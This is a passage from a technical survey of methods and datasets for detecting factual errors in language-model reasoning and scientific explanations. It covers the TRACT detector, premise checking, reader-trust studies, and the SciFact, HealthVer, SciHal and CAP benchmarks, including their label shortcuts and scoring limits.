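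The result is more damaging for RACE, which is supposed to use the reasoning. With Gemma on GPQA Diamond, it scored 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE. With Nemotron on the object-tracking problems, it scored 0.28 and 0.76. A score of 0.24 means RACE usually ranked the originally wrong responses as less suspicious than the right ones. The clash that FORCE creates between faulty reasoning and the new answer doesn't explain this reversal, because although a good detector could react to the clash, it should make those responses look more suspicious.

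The entailment check, cosine similarity and BERTScore were steadier. Outside the causal benchmark, their scores under FORCE and REMOVE never differed by more than 0.07. However, they averaged only 0.55 to 0.57, which is close to guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose.

### TRACT and the signs of unsettled reasoning

TRACT, the team's own detector, had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 20 combinations under FORCE and 14 under REMOVE. It is based on the idea that correct reasoning stabilizes while incorrect reasoning drifts. It calculates 11 features from the text of the ten responses, without using another language model. Some features describe the writing within a response, such as the number of question marks, the number of words per step, and whether hedges like "maybe" and "might" become more frequent. Others are calculated across the responses, such as the number of steps in the longest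 one.

TRACT also measures how much the vocabulary of two responses differs, both at the middle step and at the last:

difference = 1 − (words that both steps contain) ÷ (words that either step contains)

"Potassium leaves the cell" and "potassium enters the cell" share three of their five distinct words, so the difference is 0.4. "Potassium leaves the cell" and "K⁺ exits through open channels" share no words, so the difference is 1, although the two agree. TRACT puts the features on a common scale and adds them with fixed weights, so it needs no labelled training examples.

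TRACT's average AUROC was 0.70 on unaltered responses, only slightly higher than under FORCE or REMOVE. This stability arises largely because TRACT first discards lines that announce the answer. A count of the words in the reasoning would be just as stable. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient.

TRACT may also benefit from agreement between answers, even after REMOVE deletes a line such as "Final Answer: 12". The last remaining step can still state the answer, as in "Therefore, the remaining amount is 12", and TRACT compares the vocabulary of last steps across responses. On MATH-500, the group of features that includes this comparison reached an AUROC of 0.80 by itself.

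TRACT does not verify any step, so a fluent and confident falsehood can pass. The nerve passage, for example, contains no questions or hedges, and if the model repeated its mistake in every response, the vocabularies of those responses would match too. TRACT normally splits a response into steps at blank lines, so it would treat the passage as a single step and have no trend to measure.

A model can also drop its hedges without justification. In a study by Chen and colleagues, a participant examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a baseball player's statistics. The model first qualified the figures with phrases such as "I'm not sure", then restated them as facts without new evidence. TRACT, however, treats a decline in hedging as a sign of correct reasoning.

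### False premises and invalid inferences

Checking the steps means asking whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. Chen and colleagues built a system that checks these separately. A language model splits the reasoning into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. The system then checks the facts with a web search. To check the inferences, a language model translates each step into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows.

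In their example, a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model dates the launch to 1992, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. Hubble was launched in 1990, so the date is wrong, but the subtraction follows logically from it.

On 13 reasoning traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, the system found 80% of the errors, averaged over the traces, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. The system's false alarms probably arise partly because it treats missing or conflicting evidence as an error, and partly because its logic check rejects any step with even a small unstated assumption. Explanations contain many such assumptions. For example, "Potassium leaves the cell, so the voltage falls" assumes that potassium ions carry a positive charge.

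*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check mathematical solutions without a search. A language model picks out the premises of each step, then judges the step's logic using only those premises. The method distinguishes native errors, where the step itself contains a mistake, from accumulation errors, where a valid step depends on an earlier mistake. It identified errors with accuracy 6 to 16 percentage points higher than when the model was shown all the earlier steps.

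Distinguishing native errors from accumulation errors shows where to make a correction. In the potassium rationale, the claim that there is more potassium outside the cell is the native error, and "so it enters" is an accumulation error that follows from it. Correcting only the conclusion would leave the false premise in place.

A mathematics problem usually supplies its own starting facts, but a model writing a scientific explanation draws them from memory. Logic alone cannot show whether potassium is more concentrated inside or outside a cell. Checking that premise still requires a search, a probe or a judge with knowledge of physiology.

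The mix of factual and inferential errors also depends on the task. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied models reasoning over a supplied text. On logic exam questions, at least 98% of the faulty steps were reasoning errors, such as treating a sufficient condition as necessary. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, at least 97% of the faulty steps involved mishandled evidence, such as attaching a fact to the wrong person. A checker that does well on logic problems may therefore be poor at finding errors in a factual explanation.

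In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify individual steps in solutions to altered logic puzzles. Steps that drew a right conclusion from a flawed premise, which they called "fortuitous correctness", accounted for fewer than 6% of steps in five open models, while steps with wrong conclusions made up roughly 25% to 35%. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels only 71% of the time.

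A whole response has more chances to recover from a bad step. In Pham and colleagues' test set, 49.5% of the responses with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer, while only 3 of 51 non-factual rationales did for Ye and Durrett's HotpotQA questions. The newer set contains longer reasoning by stronger models, and Pham and colleagues chose responses on which model judges had disagreed. The 49.5% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary use, but it shows that checking only the final answer can miss many bad steps.

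Flawed steps inside correct answers are also hard to find automatically. On the engineering problems in *EngTrace* (2025), an arithmetic check and a model judge together found fewer than half of them.

### How false rationales affect readers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether people notice when an explanation is wrong. Eighty participants each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each group saw either the claim alone or the claim with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or both the passages and the explanation. ChatGPT had access to the passages when writing, and its explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

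Explanations and passages led to nearly the same overall accuracy, 74% and 73%, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. Reading an explanation took about 1 minute per claim, and reading the passages took 2.5. But the results differed sharply depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| Shown with the claim | Readers' accuracy, ChatGPT right | Readers' accuracy, ChatGPT wrong |
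|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, readers of its explanations did worse than people who saw no evidence. Showing readers arguments for both sides largely removed this effect, but they then did worse when ChatGPT was right.

If readers always behaved as in this table, they would be more accurate overall with explanations than with passages whenever more than about 70% of the explanations were right. A more accurate model would therefore make explanations look better on average, even if readers still accepted most of its mistakes.

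Si and colleagues also classified explanations only by their verdicts. A reader who reached the right verdict but believed a false reason for it counted as a success, so the study may understate how much false information readers absorbed.

Newer studies support parts of this result. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions also helped readers in the earlier study. When readers correctly rejected a wrong explanation without seeing the passages, about 41% of the reasons they gave pointed to a contradiction within it.

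Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited 125 high school graduates, who had enough background to follow an explanation but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. The published scores imply these rates of acceptance:

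| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by only about 2. Each rate comes from about 100 judgments, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments on wrong answers could be due to chance.

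Easy access to evidence may reduce the harm. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which participants could open two evidence passages for each claim. About 64% opened both passages every time, and only three participants never opened any. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in this setting, and participants often used the passages to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Readers of a rationale generated without retrieval have no such passages.

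## Scoring science explanations with claim-verification datasets

To measure how well a detector finds errors in scientific explanations, researchers need statements with trustworthy labels. Reusing claim-verification datasets, which already pair scientific claims with evidence texts, is faster than having experts write new labels. However, the labels in these datasets describe how a claim relates to a particular text rather than whether the claim is true.

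### How SciFact labels a claim

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims with a corpus of 5,183 abstracts, mostly from biomedicine. The claim writers, mainly life-science students, took sentences in which one paper cites another and rewrote each as a claim about a single finding. They did not see the cited abstract, so they could not copy its wording.

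Other annotators compared each claim with the cited abstract and chose one of three labels: supports, refutes or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that justified the choice. For example, an abstract supports the claim "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies" because it reports that feeding rapamycin to adult *Drosophila* extends their lives. To label this pair correctly, a checker has to know that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly.

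Researchers mostly cite papers that agree with them, so this process produces few refuted claims. An expert in language processing therefore wrote negated versions of some claims, avoiding obvious signs such as the word "not". The dataset has 556 supported claims, 337 refuted ones and 516 with not enough information. The wording of a claim reveals little about its label. A model given the claims without the abstracts chose the right label 44.5% of the time on the validation set, compared with 41.3% for always answering "supports".

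When a second annotator relabelled 232 claim-abstract pairs, agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each label covers only one claim and one abstract. Wadden and colleagues did not try to decide whether a claim is true overall, which they say would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

### A larger corpus and claims from the web

*SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) pairs 279 claims from SciFact's test set with a corpus enlarged to 500,000 abstracts. Checking all 140 million claim-abstract pairs was infeasible, so annotators checked only the 250 pairs that each of four existing systems rated most likely to contain evidence. These came to 732 distinct pairs, and 251 of them contained evidence. Unchecked pairs count as "not enough information" unless SciFact had already labeled them. Some of these default labels are probably wrong,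 because the same procedure would have found only 171 of the 209 pairs already known to contain evidence. The systems' F1 scores fell from about 0.70 on SciFact to between 0.36 and 0.52 on SciFact-Open.

The larger corpus also revealed conflicting evidence. In the original SciFact, no claim had both supporting and refuting evidence, but in SciFact-Open, 16 of the 81 claims with at least two evidence abstracts had both. These conflicts often came from differences in scope. For instance, most of the evidence contradicts the claim that drinking alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract suggests that it may reduce the risk of thyroid cancer. Annotators examined the scope of 206 pairs and found a mismatch in 44%.

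*Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* (Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2021) introduced HealthVer, a dataset built from claims that people had made online. The team collected 1,855 claims about COVID-19 from search results for 80 questions and paired them with statements from research abstracts to make 14,330 labelled pairs. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) describes these claims as harder than those in other datasets, partly because the contradicted claims are not just negations of supported ones.

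HealthVer includes the claim that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19. It gives a "supports" label to a study in which people who were probably deficient in vitamin D tested positive more often, and a "refutes" label to a comparison of 51 countries that found no correlation with recovery or death. The first result may reflect another difference between the groups, and the second does not measure the risk of infection. HealthVer also keeps claims that contain several facts. If the evidence supports one of the facts and is neutral on the others, the whole claim counts as supported.

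### Trying to score the nerve passage

The nerve passage has about ten atomic claims, one of them false. Looking up each claim in SciFact probably wouldn't be enough to score the passage, because SciFact contains specific research findings and is unlikely to include a basic statement like "potassium ions flow into the cell" in any wording. Newly written sentences need their own labels, which is why experts labeled model-written scientific text for the datasets CAP and SciFactCheck.

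Another approach is to search the corpus and have a model trained on SciFact compare each claim with the retrieved abstracts. Abstracts mostly report what a study adds to existing knowledge, so one about a mutation in a potassium channel can leave out the normal direction of flow. Broad statements on popular topics are more likely to have evidence, at least in a larger corpus. For example, SciFact-Open has 19 evidence abstracts for the claim "Obesity is determined in part by genetic factors." But just 34 of its 279 claims account for half of the evidence.

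Suppose a passage makes ten claims, nine true and one false, and the search finds support for two of the true ones and nothing on the other eight. If the scorer counts "not enough information" as false, the passage scores 20%, although 90% of its claims are true. If the scorer leaves those eight claims out, the passage scores 100%, and the error goes unnoticed.

SciFact is also poorly suited to scoring explanations of mechanisms. It defines a claim as a statement about one aspect of a scientific entity or process that can be verified from a single source, and its claim writers had to split anything longer. Labels for the separate statements would miss a false link between them, as in the version of the passage that attributes the drop in voltage to the sodium–potassium pump.

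Even when the search finds support, that support may come from one unusual study. If a model wrote that alcohol protects against cancer and the search returned only the thyroid abstract, the claim could pass. The support may also be outdated, since SciFact's abstracts all date from 2020 or earlier. *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023) notes that new research can make earlier findings obsolete.

Outside biomedicine, there is often no suitable dataset to compare an explanation with. SciFact, for example, would not help score an explanation of why a bridge fell. *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) lists 11 datasets, seven of which cover health or biomedicine. The others include a climate dataset and the paper's own SciNLP, which has 7,033 claims from papers on language processing.

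### A label that models can learn without reading

A model can score well on SciFact without learning to recognise when evidence is insufficient. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) trained three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model called BioLinkBERT, on claims paired with the evidence sentences that annotators had marked. Annotators marked no sentences for claims labelled "not enough information", so the evidence field was empty for all 243 training examples with that label and filled for all the others. A model could therefore identify the label without reading the claim, and all four models had a perfect F1 on it.

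The table compares Mistral-7B, the best of the four on SciFact, with GPT-4o, which had no training on either dataset. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Model | Tested on | Supports | Refutes | Not enough information | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SciFact | 0.868 | 0.877 | 0.823 | 0.856 |
| Mistral, trained on SciFact | SciFact | 0.865 | 0.786 | 1.000 | 0.884 |
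| Mistral, trained on HealthVer | SciFact | 0.778 | 0.557 | 0.743 | 0.693 |
| GPT-4o | HealthVer | 0.397 | 0.568 | 0.631 | 0.532 |
| Mistral, trained on SciFact | HealthVer | 0.601 | 0.529 | 0.201 | 0.444 |
| Mistral, trained on HealthVer | HealthVer | 0.711 | 0.617 | 0.627 | 0.652 |

Mistral's lead over GPT-4o on SciFact comes entirely from the shortcut on neutral examples. On the other two labels, GPT-4o averages 0.87 and Mistral averages 0.83. Mistral also leads on HealthVer after training on that dataset, and this result is more convincing because HealthVer includes evidence text for neutral examples too.

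The shortcut stops working when a model trained on SciFact is tested on HealthVer. BioLinkBERT's F1 on "not enough information" fell from 1.000 to 0.003, and Mistral's fell to 0.201. On the other two labels, Mistral scored only about 0.1 lower than when it was trained on HealthVer, so most of the loss was on the label with the shortcut.

Kumar concludes that training on HealthVer transfers well while training on SciFact does not. Both directions used 1,008 training examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, since after training on HealthVer its macro-F1 was slightly higher on SciFact (0.693) than on HealthVer (0.652). Qwen2.5-3B's results fit it less well, with macro-F1 falling from 0.536 on HealthVer to 0.379 on SciFact. SciFact's third label may also be easy to predict after training on HealthVer, because an empty evidence field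 plainly contains too little information. Mistral's score of 0.743 on that label therefore does not show that it learned to judge weak evidence.

Sarrouti and colleagues noted in 2021 that SciFact has no evidence for these claims, although the paper calls the problem previously unreported. They supplied evidence in HealthVer because SciFact lacked it. The problem is also avoidable. When Wadden and colleagues trained their original system, they used the sentences of the cited abstract most similar to the claim in place of the missing evidence.

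A smaller problem is that some SciFact claims evidently take up several rows in the Hugging Face version. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "scifact"* lists 1,261 training rows and 450 validation rows, but these parts of SciFact have only 809 and 300 claims. Kumar's test set also has 450 examples, so it probably counts some claims more than once.

### Hiding the evidence and searching for more

A researcher could test a corpus-free detector on SciFact by showing it only the claims. This reverses the dataset's purpose, which *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes as testing systems that reason over retrieved evidence rather than rely on prior knowledge. SciFact's third label, for claims on which it has no evidence, causes the most trouble. In one of Kumar's examples, GPT-4o rejected the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol". Statins lower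 cholesterol, so GPT-4o was correct, but its answer was marked wrong because SciFact had no evidence on the claim. A fairer test would use only the supported and refuted claims, because a corpus-free detector has no way to check what evidence the dataset contains.

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested models on 1,752 claims from SciFact, HealthVer and three other health datasets, keeping all three labels. With no evidence and no extra training, the best language model, Qwen3.5-27B, had a macro-F1 of 0.450. BioBERT, a much smaller classifier trained on labelled claims, reached 0.560. BioBERT is unlikely to contain more medical knowledge than Qwen, so its higher score probably comes from learning which kinds of claims tend to get which label. A corpus-free detector trained on such data could learn the same patterns, and its score would then overstate how well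 it detects factual errors.

They also gave the models abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. To measure how much this helped, they compared the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label when it sees the claim alone (p_C), the claim with search results (p_R), and the claim with the dataset's own evidence (p_G):

benefit recovered = (p_R − p_C) ÷ (p_G − p_C)

If these probabilities are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the search recovers 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%, of the possible benefit. A negative value means the search results made the correct label less likely. The average covers only claims where the dataset's own evidence helps, with each value limited to between −1 and 1. The table gives this measure for trained classifiers and macro-F1 for language models that output only a label.

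| Source of claims | Language models, claim only | Language models, with PubMed | Benefit recovered by classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA: questions about abstracts | 0.118 | 0.502 | 0.68 |
| SciFact | 0.291 | 0.486 | 0.44 |
| HealthVer | 0.453 | 0.408 | −0.03 |
| HealthFC: health claims | 0.335 | 0.471 | −0.22 |
| PUBHEALTH: fact-checked news claims | 0.257 | 0.224 | −0.38 |

The search helped most with claims that came from research abstracts. A PUBHEALTH claim may depend on a news report or an official guideline, and an abstract on the same topic can mislead a model without addressing the claim. On HealthFC, the search results hurt the classifiers but helped the language models, so whether retrieval helps or hurts depends partly on the model.

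Across all five sources, evidence from PubMed raised the language models' macro-F1 only from 0.331 to 0.343, while the datasets' own evidence raised it to 0.648. Finding the right text therefore seems harder than using it. The comparison may exaggerate this, because PUBHEALTH's evidence consists of journalists' explanations from fact-checking sites, which can come close to stating the verdict.

### SciHal and answers from a research assistant

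SciHal, a 2025 competition, comes closer to scoring generated explanations because its claims come from answers by Scopus AI, the publisher Elsevier's research assistant. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Elsevier built the dataset. The team took 488 questions from Scopus AI users and had a language model reword them to protect privacy. The questions cover engineering, environmental science, medicine, agricultural and biological sciences, and computer science. Scopus AI answered each question with up to 20 abstracts as references, and the team extracted 4,592 claims from the answers.

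To get enough errors of each kind, the team had a language model insert errors into a random 65% of the assistant's claims. The dataset therefore contains both the assistant's own errors and inserted ones, so its error rate doesn't measure how often the assistant makes errors.

Subject experts compared each claim with its reference abstracts and chose one of three labels:

- **Entailment (39%):** at least one passage clearly supports the claim and none contradicts it.
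- **Contradiction (37%):** the claim conflicts with the abstracts or distorts them.
- **Unverifiable (24%):** the abstracts do not settle the claim.

A second task divides these into eight labels. Contradictions can involve a wrong name, a wrong number, an opposite statement, missing information or a misinterpretation. The last two include errors that ReFACT's negations and swapped terms don't cover. Missing information includes dropping a necessary condition. Misinterpretation includes turning "reduces the risk by 30%" into "eliminates the risk", or implying a consensus when the abstracts disagree.

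Even experts found these distinctions hard. One expert labelled each claim, and the team compared that label with the prediction of Elsevier's own detector. When the two disagreed, as they did for about half of the claims, a second expert gave a label and a third made the final decision. On these harder claims, the first two experts agreed on which of the three main labels to use 55% of the time (kappa = 0.30). The first expert used "missing information" for 105 claims and the second for 79, but only 4 claims received that label from both.

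Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) won the three-label task with *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*. They trained two entailment models, based on ModernBERT and DeBERTa-v3-large, on the competition data and combined their predictions. Their F1, averaged over the labels and weighted by label frequency, was 0.62. The second-place team scored 0.60 by combining prompts with a classifier that reads a language model's hidden states. Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, in *From RAG to Reality*, came third with 0.59, using a DeBERTa model already trained on five entailment datasets. With eight labels, the top four teams all scored 0.47.

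The test set contains only claims on which the first expert and Elsevier's detector had disagreed, so ordinary claims would probably produce higher scores. Measured the same way against the second expert's labels, the first expert would score about 0.54. The winning score of 0.62 was measured against the final labels, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that unclear labels account for part of the difficulty. However, every test question also appears in the training data, which may have helped the trained models.

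SciHal measures whether an assistant's claims are faithful to its references. If the assistant correctly writes that potassium flows out of the nerve cell, but the referenced abstracts discuss only sodium channels, the right label is "unverifiable". A corpus-free detector could correctly judge the claim true and still lose points. SciHal is a good test for an assistant meant to summarise its sources, but it can't measure how often the assistant's statements are false.

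### Whether models give the experts' reasons

A dataset of verdicts also doesn't show whether a model has good reasons for its verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) examined this with 84 false health claims, each of which misuses a real study. Expert reviews from the site Health Feedback explain what is wrong with each claim. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B received each claim with the cited study, gave a verdict and explained it.

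GPT-5 then divided every explanation, human or generated, into separate lines of reasoning. Each line contains the study's context, its findings, a premise showing how the claim misuses them, and the name of the fallacy. A model's line of reasoning matched an expert's if both named the same fallacy and three model judges rated the other parts similar enough. For lines that didn't match, the team checked whether the study supported them and whether they were relevant and sufficient to reject the claim.

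| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected, with the full study | 74.6% | 73.4% | 44.6% |
| False claims rejected, with no evidence | 84.9% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| Claims where some reasoning matched the expert's | 32.1% | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| Lines of reasoning that matched or passed the checks | 81.7% | 80.3% | 86.9% |

GPT-5 and Qwen rejected nearly the same share of claims, but GPT-5's reasoning matched the expert's about twice as often. GPT-5's reasoning matched for at most 43% of the claims it rejected in at least one of three runs, compared with at most 21% for Qwen and 19% for Claude.

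A mismatch is often not an error. In a case about hydroxychloroquine, the expert wrote that the claim generalised too hastily. The model gave the same reason and added that the claim left out relevant evidence, and this second reason also passed the checks. The strict matching rule also produces mismatches when two explanations make the same point but name different fallacies. The three models agreed only moderately on which fallacy to name, with kappas between 0.43 and 0.51.

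The pass rates are less reliable than they look. They cover only explanations that reached the right verdict, and the models under test also served as judges. One of the researchers, who knew which model had written each explanation, rechecked the lines that had failed the first check against the study, which raised the share of Qwen's lines counted as supported from 50% to 81%.

### Whether models have seen the claims before

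All three models rejected more false claims without the study than with it. They may have learned the facts in training, or seen the Health Feedback reviews there. They may also tend to answer "incorrect" in general, and because the test had no true claims, a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Ghafoor and colleagues tried ten newer claims from 2025 and 2026, and the models still rejected most of them. GPT-5's reasoning matched the expert's more often on these than on the original claims. Memorised reviews would produce the opposite result, but ten claims are too few to settle the question.

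SciFact and HealthVer are public, so a model may have seen their claims and labels in training. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from another dataset. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a public test of broad knowledge. Five of them could reproduce questions and answer options word for word or nearly so, and their accuracy fell when the wording changed.

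Even if a model had not been trained on SciFact, it could tell supported claims from refuted ones in a closed-book test by how closely they resemble its training text. The supported claims are rewritten sentences from published papers, which the model may have been trained on, while many refuted claims are negations written for the dataset. Resemblance to training text would not help the model detect a false statement that many websites repeat.

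### Where these datasets are useful

The datasets' fixed claims and labels let researchers compare systems under the same conditions years apart, and SciFact was still in use in November 2026. Labels of this quality also take a long time to replace. SciHal's experts needed an average of 7 minutes per claim, so labelling all 4,592 claims once would take about 536 hours.

SciFact marks the evidence sentences for its claims, so a tester can check whether a system relied on the right evidence as well as whether its verdict was correct. When Wadden and colleagues gave their system the correct abstracts, its F1 was 0.747 for labels alone and 0.727 when it also had to select the right sentences. The small difference indicates that when the system chose the correct label, it usually selected the right evidence too.

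Such datasets also help show how much each part of a checker contributes to its performance. Vinod and Erk (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, built a system that splits a claim into atomic facts, compares each with a supplied document, and searches the web only for facts that remain uncertain. Its F1 on 300 biomedical examples was 0.667. This fell to 0.620 without the web search and to 0.603 without the splitting.

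Claim-verification datasets are probably most useful for detection without a corpus as training data for entailment models. Given the correct evidence sentences, a model trained only on FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia articles, labelled 67.6% of SciFact's validation claims correctly. Training on SciFact instead raised this to 75.7%, and training on FEVER and then SciFact raised it to 81.9%. Semantic entropy and one version of SelfCheckGPT use entailment models to decide whether a model's own answers agree. Training on scientific data could help these entailment models classify "K⁺ exits through open channels" and "potassium leaves the cell" as equivalent. The training examples would need evidence text for all three labels, or the model could learn SciFact's shortcut instead.

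## Expert labels for science text written by models

The most direct way to measure errors in generated scientific text is to have experts label it. Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) did this in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* for 7,339 answers to 900 questions about language technology research. SciFactCheck, published in June 2026, covers short explanations in five fields, but experts have labelled only a small sample of them.

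### Questions about prize-winning papers

Ten people with a background in language technology wrote the CAP questions, 100 in each of nine languages. Each question is about the content of one of 293 award-winning papers, for example which Indian languages a particular test set covers. The 16 models were all small and open, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They received the question, the paper's title and its first author, and sometimes the abstract, but never the full paper, so they had to supply most details from memory.

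The person who wrote each question also labelled a sample of its answers, usually eight, for whether they were fluent and whether they contained a factual error. Sinha and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if it is fluent and contains a factual error.

Someone who has read the paper and chosen the question is well placed to recognise a wrong answer. But nobody else labelled the same answers, so the labels' error rate can't be estimated. Five of the languages had only one annotator each. A difference between Italian and Telugu could therefore reflect how strict the two annotators were as much as how well the models did.

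The questions also test recall of details more than explanation. Of the 877 that a model judge sorted by type, about 58% ask for a missing detail, 14% ask for a quantity, and only 19 (2%) ask about a cause or consequence. Hallucinations were much rarer for yes-or-no questions (35%) than for questions about quantities (76%), perhaps because a guess at a yes-or-no question is often right.

The hallucination rate did not vary significantly with a paper's citation count. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models make more errors on obscure facts, because prize-winning papers are all fairly well known and even a famous paper contains details that nobody repeats.

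### Six detectors and a competition

Sinha and colleagues tested six existing detectors on CAP without further training. Five compare the answer with the paper. The sixth, SelfCheckGemma, is a version of SelfCheckGPT that runs on Gemma-2-9B and uses no reference text. The table gives macro-F1 for the two labels over all nine languages.

| Detector | Reference text | All answers | Fluent answers only |
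|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGemma | None | 0.459 | 0.530 |
| FAVA | Paper | 0.456 | 0.475 |
| HDM-2 | Paper | 0.398 | 0.460 |
| mDeBERTa, an entailment model | Paper | 0.389 | 0.518 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-XL | Paper | 0.334 | 0.407 |
| HHEM | Paper | 0.294 | 0.514 |

Most of these scores are near or below the score from random guessing. Guessing by coin flip gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 if half the answers are wrong, and less if the numbers of right and wrong answers differ.

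Surprisingly, the only method without a reference did best, but the test put the others at a disadvantage. The team cut each paper into passages, compared the answer with every passage and kept the highest error score. A correct list of Indian languages supported by only one passage could therefore look like an error. When the team supplied only the relevant section of the English papers, HDM-2's score rose by 0.12, but FAVA's fell by 0.03.

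*SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same data. The table shows macro-F1 for detecting factual errors, whether or not the answer was fluent. The share of wrong answers, p, is calculated from the published score of a system that labels every answer as wrong, which equals p ÷ (1 + p).

| Language | Answers with an error | Best team | SelfCheckGemma | Random guessing |
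|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 0.919 | 0.527 | 0.415 |
| Spanish | 67% | 0.759 | 0.483 | 0.515 |
| French | 84% | 0.860 | 0.482 | 0.447 |
| Hindi | 91% | 0.836 | 0.440 | 0.412 |
| Italian | 33% | 0.870 | 0.453 | 0.486 |
| Bengali | 98% | 0.691 | 0.432 | 0.365 |
| Gujarati | 51% | 0.641 | 0.480 | 0.475 |
| Malayalam | 56% | 0.649 | 0.465 | 0.543 |
| Telugu | 53% | 0.716 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

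SelfCheckGemma beat random guessing in only five of the nine languages. The models that wrote the answers were also weak. In Bengali, only about a dozen of the 798 answers were correct, and half of the macro-F1 depends on how a system classified those few.

The best systems all retrieved text. The English winner used GPT-5 mini with retrieved passages. In the other languages, a team called SMURFCAT won with Qwen models trained on the data together with retrieved passages. SMURFCAT made 1,514 of the 1,571 submissions, or about 168 per language, so its best scores may be partly due to luck.

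The team CUET_GOODFELLAS prompted GPT-oss-20B for a verdict, without outside data or training. It scored 0.648 in English and 0.724 in Spanish, and after the official test it scored 0.777 in French and 0.790 in Hindi. In Gujarati it scored only 0.385. The competition data include each paper's abstract, so the check may not have been purely closed-book. Still, the result fits the earlier comparisons, in which using a more knowledgeable model as the judge helped more than using a cleverer method with a small one.

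Rathva, Mishra and Malviya (2025), in *"AGI" Team at SHROOM-CAP*, trained a classifier that reads only the answer. About 100,000 of its 124,821 training examples were AI-generated texts on general topics. It had a macro-F1 of 0.85 on their validation data. On the competition data, they report scores between 0.31 and 0.51, while the organisers' later table lists scores between 0.47 and 0.62. In one example, the classifier accepted a false statement that protein folding involves quantum tunnelling at room temperature.

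### Explanations of 2,500 scientific concepts

SciFactCheck is closer to the explanations people ask for. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) collected 500 concepts in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Most come from survey papers with more than 100 citations, but the arts and humanities concepts come from an encyclopedia of philosophy.

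For each concept, the team prompted a model to write a 200-word paragraph based on its best knowledge, making only factual claims and naming no particular studies. They then used a second prompt to request references that support the paragraph. They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o mini and Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web.

The evaluation covers three types of error: claims that no trustworthy source supports, claims that overstate what is known, and false citations. Abu Ahmad and colleagues left out separate measures for wrong names, relations and numbers. The false claim that potassium flows into the nerve cell would therefore count against a model only if the search found no support for it.

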